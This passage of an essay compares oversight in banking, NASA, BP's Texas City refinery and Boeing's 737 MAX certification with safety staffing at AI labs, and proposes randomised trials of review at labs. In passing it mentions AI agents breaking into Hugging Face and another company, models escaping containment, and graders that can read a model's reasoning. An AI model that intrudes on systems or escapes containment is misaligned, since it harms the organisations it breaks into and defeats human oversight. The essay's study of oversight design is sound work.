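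The researchers dealt with this problem by comparing each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was 13.2% lower. A bank's permanent culture can't explain that result, but a new chief executive who both reduced risk and promoted the risk officer could. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes of attitude were not the whole explanation, though the researchers acknowledge that separating the two is very difficult.

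The evidence on how risk officers reduced losses is weaker. Banks with stronger risk management at first appeared to hold fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the largest banks' disproportionately large holdings.

Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, so having one didn't distinguish the banks that did well that year from those that did badly. Even in 2009, the officer was among the five best-paid people at only 43.5% of the banks. Outsiders could collect the same kind of information about AI labs, including the head of safety's pay and rank and how often the board's safety committee met. This would probably be more useful than another headcount estimate.

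### When the law required more oversight

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large American banks to adopt the kind of risk oversight that had seemed to help. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets needed a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and Haubrich) found no evidence that either requirement changed how risky the banks were.

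Their method was stronger than comparing good banks with bad ones. They compared the change in risk at banks that the law required to add a committee or officer with the change at banks that already had one. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which should be similar in most other ways.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) summarises 120 versions of an analysis of the law's effect on bank risk, using five measures of risk. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of versions and significantly higher in 14%, and the other 83% showed no significant effect. If the law had no effect and the researchers used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce a significant fall in about 2.5% of versions. The 14% is harder to attribute to chance, though the versions share much of the same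 data and so aren't 120 independent tests. One possible explanation, which the researchers had considered beforehand, is that banks take more risk when they feel somebody is watching over them.

Too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold for the study to test the chief risk officer requirement that way. A result that is not statistically significant also does not rule out a modest benefit.

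Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues also found, in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, that setting up a committee doesn't reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that the committee can still be valuable, since banks make money by taking risks and its purpose may be to ensure that the bank takes only the risks it intends to. Having both a risk committee and a chief risk officer doesn't guarantee that a bank will avoid large losses. JPMorgan Chase had both when its London office lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012).

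These findings are compatible with those of Ellul and Yerramilli. The banks with good results before 2008 had chosen to give their risk officers high rank and pay, whereas a bank could comply with Dodd-Frank by appointing a committee and ignoring it. AI labs could respond to the White House accord of September 2026 in the same way.

The banking result may still be too pessimistic for AI. Shareholders want a bank to take some risks, so a good committee might approve as many as it blocks. But nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face. A committee that prevented only accidents could be very useful at an AI lab but barely affect a bank's overall risk.

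### NASA's safety staff before *Columbia*

In February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam and described years of cuts to the shuttle workforce.

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 1997 | 2002 |
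|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees and contractors | 30,091 | 19,476 | 17,462 |
| NASA employees only | 3,781 | 2,195 | 1,718 |
| NASA employees at headquarters | 120 | 20 | 12 |

In 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that the agency was about to stop having a government team and a contractor's team check each other's work. The centre's director later threatened to resign unless NASA reversed the staffing cuts, particularly those affecting safety. By 2000 NASA had concluded that the cuts had gone too far, and it began hiring again.

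The totals can't show that the cuts caused the loss of *Columbia*. Most of the cuts were over by 1997, and dozens of successful flights followed. NASA had also lost *Challenger* in 1986, before the cuts of the 1990s and after only 24 missions. It then flew 87 missions before *Columbia*'s last. Judged only by accidents per flight, the smaller workforce might appear safer.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's findings about the position of safety staff are more persuasive. The manager responsible for the shuttle's overall safety had a safety staff of one. NASA's safety units depended for funding on the programmes they checked, which "bought" safety services from them. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at the same time, and before each launch had to give an independent assessment of work that was partly his own.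 In meetings, the safety staff usually faced people with more information and capacity for analysis.

The presidential commission on *Challenger* had already recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but left each space centre's safety staff under the centre's own director. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety organisation but found one struggling to stay intact. The office is another case in which added oversight achieved little because it lacked authority.

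The investigators compared NASA with organisations that had done better. The US Navy had run its ships' reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. For Air Force launches, a separate body, the Aerospace Corporation, checks each rocket and certifies that it is ready. The rockets it checked failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial launches. Part of this difference may be due to the Air Force using better-tested rockets, and the investigators had picked these organisations for their good records.

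They proposed a separate technical authority that would own the safety requirements and be the only body able to waive them, which went further than an independent safety department. At NASA, 3,233 of the 4,222 most critical hazards had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. An equivalent body at an AI lab would decide whether a team could switch off a safeguard for a test and when that permission would expire.

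Much of this applies to AI labs, where safety staff also depend on the builders for information and work to a launch schedule that others set. But the shuttle was a fixed design that flew for two decades, so engineers had time to write detailed requirements for each part. A technical authority at a lab would have to write new requirements for every model, often before anyone knew what the model could do.

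### The Texas City refinery and the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, reported in 2007 that BP had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% in 1999 and had asked for another 25% cut for 2005. The refinery had reduced its central training staff from 28 people to eight. On the day of the explosion, one control-room operator was responsible for three units, and some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

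Of the three accidents, this one has the clearest link between staffing and failure, because an exhausted operator with too much to monitor is more likely to miss a rising liquid level. But more operators might not have been enough. An instrument gave false readings, an alarm failed, and the people who died had been working in temporary offices that BP had placed close to the unit. An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker could not establish whether BP had deliberately withheld money from safety.

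The Baker panel's main finding was that BP had treated its low rate of personal injuries, such as falls, as a sign that the refinery was safe, when the rate was a poor measure of the danger of an explosion. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it judged its safety work by how rarely its chatbot gives offensive answers, because that rate could improve while the containment of the lab's agents got worse.

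The inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX concern safety oversight by employees of the company being overseen. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had delegated much of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf.

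According to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and considered the outcome catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf knew about this, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in this role who replied said they had felt undue pressure. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that weren't in contact with each other.

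Boeing had roughly 1,500 employees who checked its work on the FAA's behalf, so a shortage of checkers inside the company doesn't convincingly explain the oversight failure. The FAA office that oversaw them had only about 45 people, and a larger office might have pieced together the scattered safety information. The case suggests hiring more checkers outside the company before adding more inside it.

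Evaluators at AI labs are in much the same position as Boeing's delegates, except that an evaluator at an American lab usually has to persuade the company itself, which is a weaker position than having a regulator that could refuse to certify the aircraft if the delegates spoke up.

Like the reports of AI releases that went wrong, these inquiries can't show how often weak oversight leads to harm. Other refineries may have cut their budgets just as deeply without having an explosion that would prompt an inquiry.

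### How an AI lab could test the question

Researchers could detect a 7% difference in European hospitals because their data included 5,381 deaths. A study of AI labs would have far fewer incidents, but it would need about 3,300 in each of two equal groups of labs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7% difference. If the labs with weak staffing had 20 serious incidents, a study could reliably detect an improvement only if the better-staffed labs had about six or fewer. Both figures assume that incidents happen independently and that the two groups do similar amounts of risky work.

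These studies also assume that everyone counts incidents the same way. A death means the same thing in every hospital, but there is no agreed way to weigh a million sexualised images against an agent that breaks into a company and does little damage. Some alignment research is meant to prevent harm from models that don't exist yet, so its benefits wouldn't appear in a count of this year's incidents.

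Before-and-after comparisons are also harder to interpret at AI labs, because AI models change much faster than nursing does. Queensland's comparison was reasonable because nursing changed little between 2016 and 2018. A lab that doubled its safety staff just before training a more persistent model might see more escapes and wrongly conclude that the new staff were useless.

A lab could avoid most of these problems by comparing parts of its own operations over the same few months. For example, it could assign a second reviewer to a random half of its new training tasks, to look for faults such as graders that can read a model's reasoning. Auditors who didn't know which tasks had a second reviewer would then inspect all of them for remaining faults. If a single reviewer left faults in 10% of tasks and a second reviewer halved that, the lab would need about 430 tasks in each group for an 80%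 chance of detecting the difference.

The same design could test whether independence improves review. The lab would give every task a second reviewer. For a random half of the tasks, that reviewer would come from the builders' team, and for the other half, from staff who report elsewhere. If the outsiders found more faults in the same number of hours, that would be direct evidence for a separate reporting line, which neither the bank studies nor the accident inquiries can provide.

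Tasks often share code, so one mistake can cause the same fault in dozens of them. The lab would then have to assign whole families of tasks to each kind of review, and would need considerably more than 860 tasks.
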